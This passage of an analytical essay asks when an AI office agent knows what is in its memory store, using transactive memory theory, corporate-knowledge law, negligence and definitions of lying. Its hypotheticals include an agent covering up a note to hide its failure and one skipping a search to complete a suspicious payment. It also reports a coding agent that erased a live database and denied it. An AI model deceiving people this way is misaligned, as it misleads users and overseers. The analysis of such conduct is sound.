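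| Search with SVMRank | 64.3 | 10.3 | 20.5 | 20.3 |

The gain on ALFWorld is large. On WebArena it is two more successes in 88 tasks, and it disappeared with another of the rerankers. None of the test tasks was in the repository, but some shared a website or a similar room layout with tasks that were. Records from other types of task still helped. Agents that could retrieve only those records succeeded in 59.9 percent of the ALFWorld tasks.

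Consumers benefited from the records of both weaker and stronger models. Three producers supplied 98.6 percent of the ALFWorld repository, but the other 31 supplied nearly a third of what consumers retrieved with similarity search, so small contributors can matter a good deal. Kim and colleagues did not test what happens if a producer contributes malicious records.

### Transactive memory or a library?

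The repository is useful whatever we call it, but the name affects what we should say about the agents that use it. Lewis and Herndon (2011) define a transactive memory system as a shared division of cognitive labor. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) lists the three signs researchers usually look for: members recognize each other's specialities, trust each other's expertise and coordinate their work. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) reports that researchers have come to treat all three as necessary.

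Kim and colleagues' repository has something like trust, because its rerankers can use facts about a record's producer, such as the producer's scores on other tests. The other two signs are mostly missing. No agent takes responsibility for a subject or leaves one to the others, and Kim and colleagues present the lack of coordination as an advantage. A consumer doesn't need to know who knows what, because the search finds the record.

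Wegner and colleagues' comparison with computers supports this. Some computers share memory by reading from and writing to a single storage area. People can't do this because their brains aren't connected, so they need directories of what other people remember. The repository is a single storage area. If a producer shut down, its records would remain in the repository, whereas a person whose partner leaves loses access to what the partner remembered.

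The repository is therefore closer to a library with a very good librarian. A new agent is in the same position as the library visitor with the atlases. LLMA-Mem comes closer to Wegner's idea because it uses its profiles to assign tasks to agents. Hivemind's agents also have to get information from one another, since it is not all stored in one place.

Even these systems may lack the history that couples have. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Transactive memory development in the emerging digital environment*, argue that teams with changing members and teams that include AI challenge the original account of how transactive memory develops. The partners in the 1991 experiment had been close for an average of 20 months. An agent can read a full directory as soon as it starts, but it then depends on whoever wrote it.

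### Can a group know what no member knows?

Wegner and his early collaborators described transactive memory as belonging to the group. Their definition, quoted in *Transactive Memory Systems* (2013), includes both the members' own memories and the communication between them. However, *Transactive memory in small intimate groups* identifies two difficulties for the theory: deciding whether to study the individual or the group, and measuring whether a group's memory goes beyond its members' own.

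The 1991 experiment by Wegner and colleagues illustrates the second difficulty. They counted an item as remembered by the couple if either partner recalled it when tested alone, so the experiment couldn't have shown that a couple knew something neither partner did. The results concern how couples divide the work of remembering.

Suppose the company has two agents with separate stores. One has note A, and the other has a note that the crane at Dock 4 is broken. Neither agent alone can tell that today's heavy machine can't be unloaded. If nothing brings the two notes together, the group has the evidence but doesn't know the conclusion. If the agents reliably consult each other before each delivery, the group is ready to reach the conclusion. But nobody has reached it yet, so the group has at most a disposition to form the belief, as with the judgment that a giraffe wouldn't fit in a mailbox.

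A stronger example is a single fact that the group has stored in parts. Suppose the company gives one agent the first half of a supplier's account number and the other agent the second half, to make theft harder. Neither agent knows the whole number, but together they can produce it whenever a payment is due. They don't have to infer it, because the company had the whole number and divided it. If the two agents reliably put it back together, there is a good case that the group knows the number between payments.

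An assessor can test for this by asking each agent alone and then letting them communicate. If only the group succeeds, and no person has to tell the agents what to combine, the ability belongs to the group.

With AI, however, what counts as a group is partly a matter of choice. The two agents could run on the same model, and a developer could describe them as one agent with two stores. The account number would then be an ordinary entry split in two, and the question would be whether that one agent believes it. The assessor should say which system the claim is about, as a court must when it decides whether to combine what a company's employees separately know.

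## Borrowing the law's rules on what a company knows

Courts often have to decide what a company knew, such as whether it knew a product was dangerous when it sold it. A company has no mind to examine, so judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States have developed rules for whose knowledge counts as the company's.

A court might use these rules to decide whether the company that runs the office agent knows what is in the agent's store. A philosopher or an engineer might also use them as a model for what the agent itself knows, but only by analogy, because the rules are about people and companies, and AI systems are not legal persons.

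### Knowing something through someone else

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf and under the control of another, called the principal. An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense, so it is clearer to call the legal kind a representative.

*When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) explains how courts impute a representative's knowledge to the principal. In one example, an art collector called Isabella sends Bernard to buy land for a museum. Before the sale, Bernard learns that Maisie has an unrecorded claim on the land, but he doesn't tell Isabella. The law treats Isabella as if she knew, so she has to honor Maisie's claim.

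Isabella can't avoid imputation by proving that Bernard kept the news from her, or even that she told him to keep it from her. The law generally imputes a representative's knowledge to the person represented, but not the reverse. If Isabella knows that a painting is a forgery and Bernard sells it believing it to be genuine, the law doesn't treat Bernard as knowing. Nor does it impute facts that a representative has forgotten, although some courts presume that people remember what they learned recently, because they may benefit from claiming to have forgotten it.

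Courts disagree about whether it matters where the representative learned the fact. In an English case from 1884, a company's secretary heard, on the day of a relative's funeral, about a claim on some of the company's shares. The court held that the company didn't know, because the secretary wasn't on company business at the time. Most American courts would ask only whether the fact mattered to the secretary's work.

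The adverse-interest exception protects a principal whose representative has turned against them. If the seller bribes Bernard to hide Maisie's claim, the law doesn't impute his knowledge of it to Isabella. But the law does impute that knowledge if he hides the claim only to earn his commission, because Isabella chose to pay him that way. The exception also doesn't apply when an innocent person dealt with Bernard and reasonably believed he was acting for Isabella. English lawyers have called this the fraud exception, but a UK Supreme Court judge suggested dropping the name because the exception isn't limited to fraud and is better seen as part of the general rule.

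### Finding the person whose knowledge counts

Some laws apply only if the company itself was at fault or knew something. A lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018), a professional body for English barristers, traces the traditional test for this to a case about a ship that ran aground after its poorly maintained engines failed. Viscount Haldane, one of the judges, looked for the person who was the company's "directing mind and will". Under this test, the company knows what that person knows. According to *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026), the United Kingdom and Canada still attribute wrongs by such people directly to the company. For wrongs by more junior employees, the company may be liable only as their employer.

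The Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995) made the test more flexible. Two managers at a Hong Kong investment company had used money under the company's management to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company. New Zealand law required an investor that knew it held such a stake to disclose it, but neither the managing director nor the board knew about the purchase. The Privy Council, a court in London that heard appeals from New Zealand, decided that the company knew it held the stake. Given the purpose of the disclosure law, the company knew what the person who had bought the shares with its authority knew, whether or not that person was its directing mind.

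Lord Hoffmann wrote in *Meridian* that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only the rules that attribute people's acts to it. On this view, there may be no single answer to what a company knows, because the answer can depend on which law the court is applying and what that law is for.

### Adding up what employees know

Sometimes a company has the relevant information only in pieces. In the 1980s, US banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. James McDonough withdrew more than that from the Bank of New England on 31 occasions by giving a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank didn't report the withdrawals in time, and a jury convicted it but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers.

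In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew through their work. Under this instruction, if three employees each knew a different part of a reporting rule, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that it could then be guilty merely because its employees communicated badly. The court reasoned that companies divide information among their employees and shouldn't be able to plead innocence because no one employee had all of it.

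The case supports this doctrine of collective knowledge less strongly than it first appears. The jury could also convict if a single employee knew the rule, and there was evidence that some did. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable but once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". Adding up employees' knowledge also wasn't enough for guilt, because the prosecution had to show that the bank had acted willfully, for instance through flagrant indifference to its duties.

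Other courts have rejected the doctrine. Science Applications International, a contractor, had promised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it had no conflicts of interest. The government accused it of making false claims for payment, and the trial judge gave the jury a similar instruction about collective knowledge. The D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the law on false claims doesn't allow such an instruction. *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010), a summary of the case by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes the objection that the government could prove guilty knowledge by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge".

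Suppose one employee knows only that the company advises a regulator on recycling metal, and another knows only that the company works for a firm that wants to sell recycled metal. Neither knows that there is a conflict of interest. A court that combines the employees' knowledge would find that the company knew both facts, but a court that requires one person to have known both would find that it didn't. Gibson Dunn (2011), a law firm, describes securities-fraud rulings that refused to combine different people's states of mind. Petrin cites other American cases that did combine them, so the doctrine remains contested.

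### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and wilful blindness

The law sometimes treats people as knowing things they never learned. In another of DeMott's examples, a real estate agent called Dora sees small piles of sawdust around a building. She knows that this is a sign of termites, but she doesn't check. Legally, she has "reason to know" about the termites, because she could infer from the sawdust that they are probably there. Even if she had never visited the building, she could still be someone who "should know" about them if she had a duty to inspect it.

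Both cases involve constructive knowledge in a broad sense, since Dora ought to have found out. Wilful blindness is worse because the person avoids the truth on purpose. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) takes two conditions for wilful blindness from a US Supreme Court decision. The fact must be highly probable, and the person must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An English court has distinguished five grades of knowledge, from actual knowledge, through shutting one's eyes to the obvious, to knowing enough that an honest and reasonable person would ask questions.

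Suppose the supplier writes that its bank account hasn't changed and that a message giving a new one is a fraud. The table shows how the three ideas would apply to a clerk who pays the wrong account, and what might correspond to them in the office agent.

| Legal idea | The clerk | The office agent, by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Has read the supplier's letter | Has the letter in its context window |
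| Constructive knowledge | Left the letter unopened, although opening letters is part of the job | Has the letter in its store but didn't run the search that would have found it |
| Wilful blindness | Suspected fraud and avoided the supplier's letters until the payment had gone | Noted that the new account looked suspicious, then skipped a search in order to complete the payment |

The middle row is difficult to apply to an agent. A clerk who read the letter last week still actually knows what it said, even while thinking about something else. If the agent read the letter last week and wrote a note about it, the legal categories don't settle whether the note is like the clerk's memory or like the unopened letter. Someone has to decide whether the store works like a memory before they can decide whether an entry the agent hasn't retrieved is something it knows or something it should have found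 out.

### What a company knows through its AI agent

A company can know much of what is in its AI agent's store without any special rule for AI. The office agent's company knows about Dock 4 because its warehouse manager does, and knows its refund policy because people there wrote it. The hard cases involve information that reached only the agent. For example, the supplier might email its warning about the fraud to an address only the agent reads.

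The Law Commission recommends legal reforms in England and Wales. Its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) explains that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. When an offense or a claim requires knowledge, the relevant person must have had it, and the AI system's knowledge doesn't count. A company is generally criminally liable only if the law attributes a human being's actions and state of mind to it, or if a special provision applies.

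In the Law Commission's example, a company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements persuade more people to invest, and it starts making them. No employee checks the messages or knows that any are false. It is an offense to make such statements knowingly or recklessly to get someone to invest. The AI system can't commit this offense, so the prosecution would have to show that the company itself knew or was reckless.

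Petrin reaches a similar view of existing law in several countries. Only humans and legal entities can be representatives whose wrongs count against a principal, and a computer program is an instrument that its user acts through. In May 2026, Petrin saw no sign that courts or legislatures were about to change this. Victims should still have a remedy in most cases, because someone will have been at fault in designing, testing or supervising the system. But a gap can remain when an offense requires knowledge that no person or company behind the AI had.

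So under these rules, a court couldn't simply impute the supplier's warning from the AI agent to the company, as it would from Bernard to Isabella. But if the company told suppliers to write to that address, the court might reach the same result without finding that the agent knew anything. It could treat the agent's inbox as the company's own mailbox, or decide that the company should have arranged for a person to see fraud warnings.

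This could change. Legal Futures reports in *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality* that the Law Commission found it unclear whether any current AI system was advanced enough for legal personality, but expected the option to receive more attention as the technology improved. Meanwhile, scholars can use the law of representatives without claiming that it already applies to AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses it to identify problems such as an AI agent having information that its user lacks.

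### Four conditions for an artificial agent's knowledge

In *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, Chopra and White (2005) ask separately when an artificial agent knows something and when its principal does. They develop their answers in a book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, where they also argue for giving such agents legal personhood.

Chopra, in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, sets out their account. An artificial agent knows a proposition if and only if it meets four conditions:

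1. The proposition is true.
2. The agent has ready access to the information.
3. The agent can use the information to do its job.
4. The agent acquired access to the information through a reliable process.

The main example is the statement "Amazon.com knows my shipping address". By this account, the statement implies that the address is correct, that Amazon's system can get it from a database without an impossibly long computation, and that the system can use it to send the customer books. It also implies that the address got into the database through code that was reasonably free of bugs and checked the data properly.

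Changing the example shows what each condition excludes. If the customer has moved, the address Amazon has is wrong, so Amazon no longer knows where the customer lives. If the address survives only in a damaged archive that would take years to decode, Amazon doesn't have ready access to it. If the address is in a format that the shipping software can't read, the system can't use it. And if a bug replaced the address with another customer's, and the first customer later happened to move in with the second, Amazon has the right address only by luck.

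None of the conditions includes belief, which most theories of knowledge require. We can therefore use Chopra and White's account to say that the office agent knows something without first deciding whether it believes anything.

| Condition | Note A (Dock 4) | Passage B (refunds) | Entry C (planted account) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes, while deliveries go to Dock 4 | Yes, if the handbook is up to date | No |
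| Ready access | For questions that retrieve it | For questions that retrieve it | For questions that retrieve it |
| Usable in its job | Yes, to direct drivers | Yes, to answer customers | Yes, to make payments |
| Reliably acquired | Yes, if the manager was well placed to know and the agent took an accurate note | Yes, if the developer loaded the official text | No |

The agent knows A and B if ordinary questions usually retrieve them. It doesn't know C, which fails two conditions, but it may still believe it. Suppose the supplier later happened to switch to the account in C. The entry would then be true, but the agent still wouldn't know it, because it got the number from someone who was trying to deceive it.

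B does better here than in the comparison with Otto's notebook, because the fourth condition requires that a reliable process stored the passage, even if the agent never accepted it. A developer who loads the right handbook satisfies that condition just as well as an agent that takes careful notes.

The second condition is the vaguest. Chopra says that information can be more or less accessible, both physically and computationally, and that what counts as knowledge depends on how strict one wants to be about each. This doesn't settle whether an agent that finds A for only one of the two questions about the printer has ready access to A, and an access table would describe that agent better.

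The conditions may also count too much as knowledge. Chopra starts from an example by Andy Clark, in which a passer-by asks someone whether they know the time, and the person says "Yes" while reaching for their phone. But by saying this, the person might be promising to find out. An office agent with a fast web search could meet the conditions for knowing the opening hours of every hardware store in the country, if it might need them for its work. Most people would say that it can look these up rather than that it knows them. The requirement that the information be useful in the agent's job excludes mountain heights but not opening hours.

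Chopra compares this account with Georges Dreyfus's description of how Tibetan monks are educated. The monks memorize their texts because being able to look something up isn't enough, and the texts have to shape how they think. This standard is stricter than the four conditions. An agent could meet all four for A and still fail the earlier test with the broken crane, because nothing prompted it to search.

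### A score for how well a company can find something out

Perrier tries to turn ready access and reliability into numbers. He treats a company's databases and AI tools as part of its mind, following Clark and Chalmers, and gives each method of finding something out a score between 0 and 1:

score = [1 / (1 + T/T₀)] × (1 − total error)

T is the method's expected time, and T₀ is a reference time that depends on the situation. The first factor is close to 1 when T is much smaller than T₀, and falls to one half when they are equal. The total error combines the chances that the search misses the information or returns the wrong thing, that the model misstates what it found, and that the final check gives the wrong result. If these errors are independent, the total is 1 minus the chance that all three steps succeed.

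Suppose the office agent takes 2 seconds to find and check the refund policy, and T₀ is 10 seconds. The three error rates are 10, 5 and 2 percent.

- Speed: 1 / (1 + 2/10) = 0.833
- Total error: 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.162
- Score: 0.833 × (1 − 0.162) ≈ 0.70

For Perrier, the company knows a fact if its best available method scores at or above a threshold, which can depend on the stakes and the legal standard. Here, the company knows the refund policy if the threshold is 0.6 but not if it is 0.8.

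Perrier wants companies to use cautious estimates of the error rates. Suppose the 10 percent came from a test of 200 questions. By one standard formula, the company could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was no higher than about 18.7 percent. Using that figure lowers the score to 0.63. A company could claim a higher score by testing the same system on more questions.

The score can also separate the legal standards. A company has actual knowledge if it used a method that scores high enough, and constructive knowledge if it had such a method but didn't use it. It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoids a search that would have been quick and nearly certain to succeed, for example by keeping incriminating documents out of the search index. It is reckless if it relies on a method it knows is unreliable, and negligent if it fails to maintain reasonable systems.

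To judge a company as a whole, Perrier gives each relevant fact a weight and calculates what share of the total weight belongs to facts that pass. If the dock number has a weight of 1, the refund policy 2 and the supplier's account 5, and only the first two pass, the company scores only 3/8 even though it knows two of the three facts.

### Why speed is a poor measure of knowledge

The formula can rank a slow, reliable method below a fast, unreliable one. Perrier's own simulation compares an old-fashioned company, which searches its documents by keyword, with a modern one, which searches by meaning and has a language model check the results. The documents describe wrongdoing in euphemisms, such as "market harmony" for price fixing, and in two of the four tasks the keyword search missed what it needed. In another task, the keyword search made no errors but took 5.9 seconds, so it scored 0.63,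 below the simulation's threshold of 0.7. The modern search took about 2 seconds and would have stayed above the threshold until its error rate reached about 15 percent.

So a company that was wrong in one case out of seven would count as knowing the fact, but one that was always right would not, because its search took four seconds longer. A four-second difference rarely affects whether a company knows something. With T₀ at 10 seconds, as in the simulation, even a perfect method fails if it takes longer than about 4.3 seconds.

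A longer reference time helps in some cases. Suppose the office agent can confirm the supplier's account by having a colleague call the supplier, which takes ten minutes and is always accurate. With T₀ at 10 seconds, the call scores 0.02. With T₀ at one hour, it scores 0.86, slightly more than the 0.84 that the agent's two-second search would get. Which method looks better therefore depends on the choice of T₀. For a payment due on Friday, a deadline would make more sense than a gradual penalty, since any method that finishes by Friday is fast enough.

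The score has two further problems as a measure of what the agent itself knows. First, it measures how well a search would work, so it stays the same whether the agent searches before every delivery or never does. That suits constructive knowledge, but whether an agent believes A depends partly on how often it searches. Second, the score is only as reliable as the final check. If that check only confirms that the answer matches the store, entry C passes, and the agent scores well for quickly finding a false account number.

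### What the analogy can show

Imputation has purposes that have little to do with describing minds. DeMott argues that it removes the temptation to stay ignorant. If Isabella could avoid Maisie's claim by not knowing about it, she would have reason to hire people who kept bad news to themselves. She could also keep the benefit of a deal that went well and disown Bernard when one went badly. Imputation also gives companies a reason to choose and train staff carefully and to build good systems for reporting information. It can apply even when a principal has done nothing wrong, partly because a simple rule is easier for courts to use.

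Isabella doesn't believe that Maisie has a claim on the land, and no one in court has to think she does. DeMott calls imputation a legal fiction, but a harmless one, because people understand it as a way of assigning responsibility. So a court could be right to rule that a company "knew" what was in its AI agent's store even if neither the company nor the agent believed it.

These purposes also support the first use of the law more than the second. A company that might be held responsible for warnings in its agent's store has a reason to make sure that someone reads them. Saying that the agent knew about the warnings gives the agent no such reason, unless its developer changes how it works.

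The doctrine of collective knowledge shows how much the two uses can differ. Suppose the office agent's store contains note A and a separate note that the crane at Dock 4 is broken, but the agent never retrieves them together and sends a heavy machine there. Following *Bank of New England*, a court might hold the company responsible for everything its system had on file. That could be a sensible way to make companies connect their records. But combining the agent's entries in this way can't make it believe that the machine will be stuck.

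*Meridian* may be the most useful case to borrow from, because under it what a company knows depends on why someone is asking. An engineer who wants to know why the machine went to Dock 4 needs to know what the agent retrieved that morning. An insurer deciding whether the company should have prevented the accident needs to know what a reasonable search would have found. The engineer can therefore truthfully report that the agent didn't know about the crane, while the insurer truthfully reports that the company should have known about it.

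## Judging a false denial as a lie, negligence or an honest mistake

Suppose a driver with a load of frozen food asks the office agent on Friday whether the delivery dock has changed. The agent replies, "I have no record of a change of dock." Note A, which lists Dock 4 as the new delivery dock, has been in the agent's store since Tuesday. The driver waits at Dock 2, which is closed, and $800 worth of food spoils. The company will want to know whether the agent lied, was careless or made an honest mistake.

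The agent could have denied the change in three ways:

| Statement | What makes it false | What the agent must believe to be lying |
|---|---|---|
| "The dock hasn't changed" | Deliveries have moved to Dock 4 | That the dock has changed |
| "I don't know of any change" | The agent knows of the change | That it knows of one |
| "I have no record of a change" | Note A is in the store | That it has a record |

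An inspector can open the store and show that the agent's actual reply was false. Showing that it was a lie is harder, even for someone who thinks the agent believes that deliveries go to Dock 4. People often remember a fact without remembering whether they wrote it down, and an agent could likewise believe that deliveries go to Dock 4 without believing that it has a record of this.

### What counts as a lie

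The traditional definition of lying has four conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). The speaker must make a statement, believe it is false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it.

By this definition, a true statement can be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he believes the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, but the prisoner has still lied. It isn't a lie to mislead someone by saying something you believe is true. If the agent had read note A and told the driver, "The staff handbook doesn't mention a change of dock," it would have misled the driver without lying.

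Philosophers disagree about whether a liar has to intend to deceive. Thomas Carson describes a student who cheated but tells a college dean that he didn't. The student doesn't expect the dean to believe him, but he knows the dean punishes only students who confess. Carson thinks the student is lying because he vouches for the truth of what he says. Some critics reply that the student does intend to deceive. Others say he can't vouch for a statement when he thinks the dean already knows it is untrue.

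If Carson is right, the company doesn't have to show that the agent was trying to mislead the driver. It still has to show that the agent didn't believe what it said, but Carson doesn't require that the agent believed it was false. Seana Shiffrin similarly holds that people lie when they assert something without qualification while having no view on whether it is true.

Some people deny that AI systems can lie at all. The computer scientist James Hendler argues in *Would AI Lie to You?* (Communications of the ACM) that lying requires an intention and that AI systems have none. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) argues that language models can't even make assertions, because human assertion depends on respect for the listener's goals in the conversation. Those who think AI can make assertions point out that passengers learn the same thing from an airport announcement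 whether a person or a computer makes it. Almotahari answers that if the computer's announcement doesn't depend on cooperation, passengers learn from it in a different way, perhaps as they would from a reliable clock.

These objections apply to everything an agent says, so they don't help distinguish a deliberate denial from a failed search. *AI Deception* (2023) argues that people can still identify deceptive behavior in systems that don't, strictly speaking, have beliefs. An assessor who takes this approach can ask whether the agent otherwise acts as if it has the note, and whether it denies this to mislead the driver.

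### Five histories of the same sentence

The agent's reply could have come about in at least five ways:

- No search: the agent answered without searching its store.
- Missed note: it searched, but the search returned the passage on refunds and not note A.
- Overlooked note: the search returned A along with nine other results, and the model answered without taking A into account.
- Cover-up: the model processed A and denied having it. The agent should have told every driver about Dock 4 on Tuesday, and mentioning the note would have revealed that it hadn't.
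- Instructed denial: the company had told the agent to deny having any record of a change, because it didn't want to pay for deliveries that went to the wrong dock.

The table lists a verdict for each. A reply can be both negligent and an honest mistake, because a sincere statement can be careless.

| History | Lie? | Negligence? | Honest mistake? | Belief the verdict assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
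| No search | No, though Carson might say yes if the agent had no view about its records | Yes, if it should have searched | Yes, if it thought it had no record | The agent isn't drawing on any belief that it has a record |
| Missed note | No | Only if it should have searched better or again | Yes | The agent believes it has no record |
| Overlooked note | No | Yes, if reasonable care would have caught the note | Yes | The agent believes it has no record, although the note is in its context window |
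| Cover-up | Yes | No, because the denial is deliberate | No | The agent believes it has a record |
| Instructed denial | Yes, by the company, and arguably by the agent if it had found the note | Possibly, if the agent should have checked | For the agent, yes, if it accepted what the company told it | The company believes there is a record, and the agent may or may not |

The instructed denial is the hardest to judge. A servant who tells a visitor "Madam is not at home" isn't lying if both understand this as a polite way of saying that she won't see anyone, but the driver has no reason to take the agent's reply that way. Some philosophers also hold that people don't lie when they speak under duress, and it is unclear whether an agent following its developer's or operator's instructions is in a comparable position. None of this excuses the company, which can lie to the driver through the agent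 even if the agent itself can't lie.

The agent that never searched would have come closer to lying if it had said "I've checked, and there is no record", because its context window showed no search. An accurate reply would have been "I haven't checked". An agent whose search missed the note could truthfully have said "I searched and didn't find one".

### Why a standing belief doesn't turn a failed search into a lie

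Some of the theories discussed earlier count note A as a standing belief even when the agent hasn't retrieved it. That doesn't mean an agent lied if it missed the note and contradicted it, because people often contradict their standing beliefs without lying. Suppose a woman put her spare key in a winter coat last month. A neighbor asks whether she has a spare, and she says no. She would have remembered the key at once if the neighbor had mentioned the coat, so it is natural to say she believed all along it was there. She was mistaken, but nobody would call her a liar.

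The traditional definition correctly implies that the woman didn't lie, because she didn't intend the neighbor to believe anything false. Don Fallis once proposed a definition without this condition, in which people lie when they assert something they believe to be false. If that includes beliefs that have slipped the speaker's mind, the woman lied. The proposal is more plausible if it covers only beliefs the speaker is drawing on at the time.

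A liar's belief about the truth also helps explain the lie. In the cover-up, the agent denies having the note because of what the note would reveal. But when the search misses the note, the note has no effect on the reply. So someone can hold that the agent believed A all week and still conclude its denial was an honest mistake.

### Negligence without belief

Negligence doesn't require the agent to have believed anything about its records. Roughly, a person is negligent if they owe someone a duty of care, fail to take reasonable care, and cause harm as a result. A clerk who doesn't open the file before telling a driver that there is no record can be negligent because they don't know what is in it.

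How much checking is reasonable depends on its cost and on what could go wrong. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from a pier. Someone should take a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a search costs one cent, and a denial without a search has a 2 percent chance of causing an $800 loss. The expected loss is

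0.02 × $800 = $16,

which is 1,600 times the cost of the search. Even if the chance of a loss were only one in 50,000, the expected loss would be 1.6 cents, still more than the search costs.

This slightly overstates the value of searching, because a search doesn't always prevent the loss. Using the earlier figures, a search returns A 80 percent of the time and the agent then uses it 90 percent of the time, so a search prevents the loss in 72 percent of cases. A search is therefore worth 0.72 × $16 = $11.52, leaving an expected loss of $4.48.

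The same reasoning shows when the agent can stop checking. Suppose it could call the warehouse, which would cost $5 in staff time and always give the right answer. The call would be worth making if the agent had no other way to check, since $5 is less than $16. But after a search has found nothing, the call could save at most $4.48, so the agent needn't call under the formula. A second search in different words would be worth making if it reduced the expected loss by more than a cent. An agent that missed the note could therefore be negligent for giving up after one search, but not for failing to call.

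The formula applies to what someone could have estimated beforehand. The spoiled food doesn't prove that the agent was careless, because a loss can happen even after every reasonable check. When the agent overlooked the note, it had already run the search, and the relevant precaution was rereading ten short results, which would probably have taken very little effort.

### Who has the duty to check

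An AI agent can't owe a legal duty because it isn't a legal person. A human representative who exceeds their authority can share liability with the company they represent. *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will*, by the US law firm Venable, points out that an AI agent can't share liability, and that US courts haven't settled how the law governing representatives applies to AI agents.

The company that runs the office agent is the most obvious party to owe drivers a duty, because it invites them to rely on the agent's answers. The developer might also be at fault if it built a retriever that returns too few results, or assured the company that the agent always checks its notes. Engineers can still say the agent itself "should have searched", meaning that its job or instructions required it to.

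One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's small claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. After their grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot said Moffatt could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even after traveling. Moffatt booked two flights. The airline then refused the reduced fare because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page stating this policy.

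The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. This requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. In the tribunal's view, Air Canada was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

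The tribunal didn't find that the chatbot had lied or that it believed anything. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need any to reach its decision. As in the driver's case, the correct information was available elsewhere in the company's own material. Barry Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental extension of earlier law, which had focused on preprogrammed tools.

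In May 2026, a German appeals court in Hamm reached a similar result. A chatbot had wrongly described two managers of a company offering beauty treatments as medical specialists. The company's website had never made this claim, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct under competition law. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected the defense that the chatbot was a third party. The ruling was not yet final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

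In LG München I (2026), a Munich court held Google directly liable for false claims in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court distinguished these summaries from lists of links because they combine sources into new statements, some of which appear in none of the sources. The court issued only an interim injunction, and So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google disputes the ruling.

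The companies in these cases were responsible for what their systems told the public, regardless of what those systems believed. A court could likewise hold the office agent's company liable to the driver in all five histories. The company would still need to know which history had occurred to prevent another false denial.

### Whether people would call it a lie

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) reports an experiment in which participants considered actions by artificial and other agents. They judged how wrong the action was, how much blame the agent deserved, and whether it knew what it was doing. The experiment varied factors including the type of agent and what the agent knew. The table shows how strongly each of these two factors affected the judgments, on a scale (partial eta squared) from 0 for no effect to 1.

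| Judgment | Effect of the type of agent | Effect of what the agent knew |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.001 | 0.189 |
| Blame | 0.038 | 0.219 |
| Knowledge | 0.009 | 0.574 |

The type of agent had a small but statistically significant effect on blame and no significant effect on the other two judgments. What the agent knew had a far larger effect on all three. These judgments weren't about lying, but they suggest that people who heard about the cover-up might judge the office agent much as they would a clerk, and would want to know whether it had read the note.

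Such answers also depend on how researchers ask. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) warns that the same person may spontaneously describe a robot in mental terms, then deny on reflection that it has a mind. A driver who says "that thing lied to me" may therefore be expressing annoyance more than a considered view about the agent's beliefs.

### Evidence that separates the histories

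Communications of the ACM reports that an AI coding agent from Replit erased a live database and then denied doing it. The denial alone doesn't show whether the agent was covering up the deletion or no longer had a record of it in its context window.

Logs can settle part of the question. The search log shows whether the office agent searched, and the returned text shows whether note A reached the model. The instructions show whether the company asked for the denial. If the model had the note and no instruction to deny it, the assessor still has to determine whether the model overlooked the note or deliberately concealed it.

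A line in the model's written reasoning such as "the note shows that I should have warned them, so I'll say there isn't one" would be strong evidence of a lie, but the absence of such a line is much weaker evidence of honesty. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda warn in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and that more capable models may learn to deceive without writing down their intentions.

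The agent's other actions can be more revealing. Smith and colleagues think the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what the deceiver says. A chatbot that only talks provides little evidence of this kind, but an agent that uses tools can provide more. If the office agent tells the driver that there is no record and then uses the note to book a forklift at Dock 4, it evidently hasn't overlooked the note.

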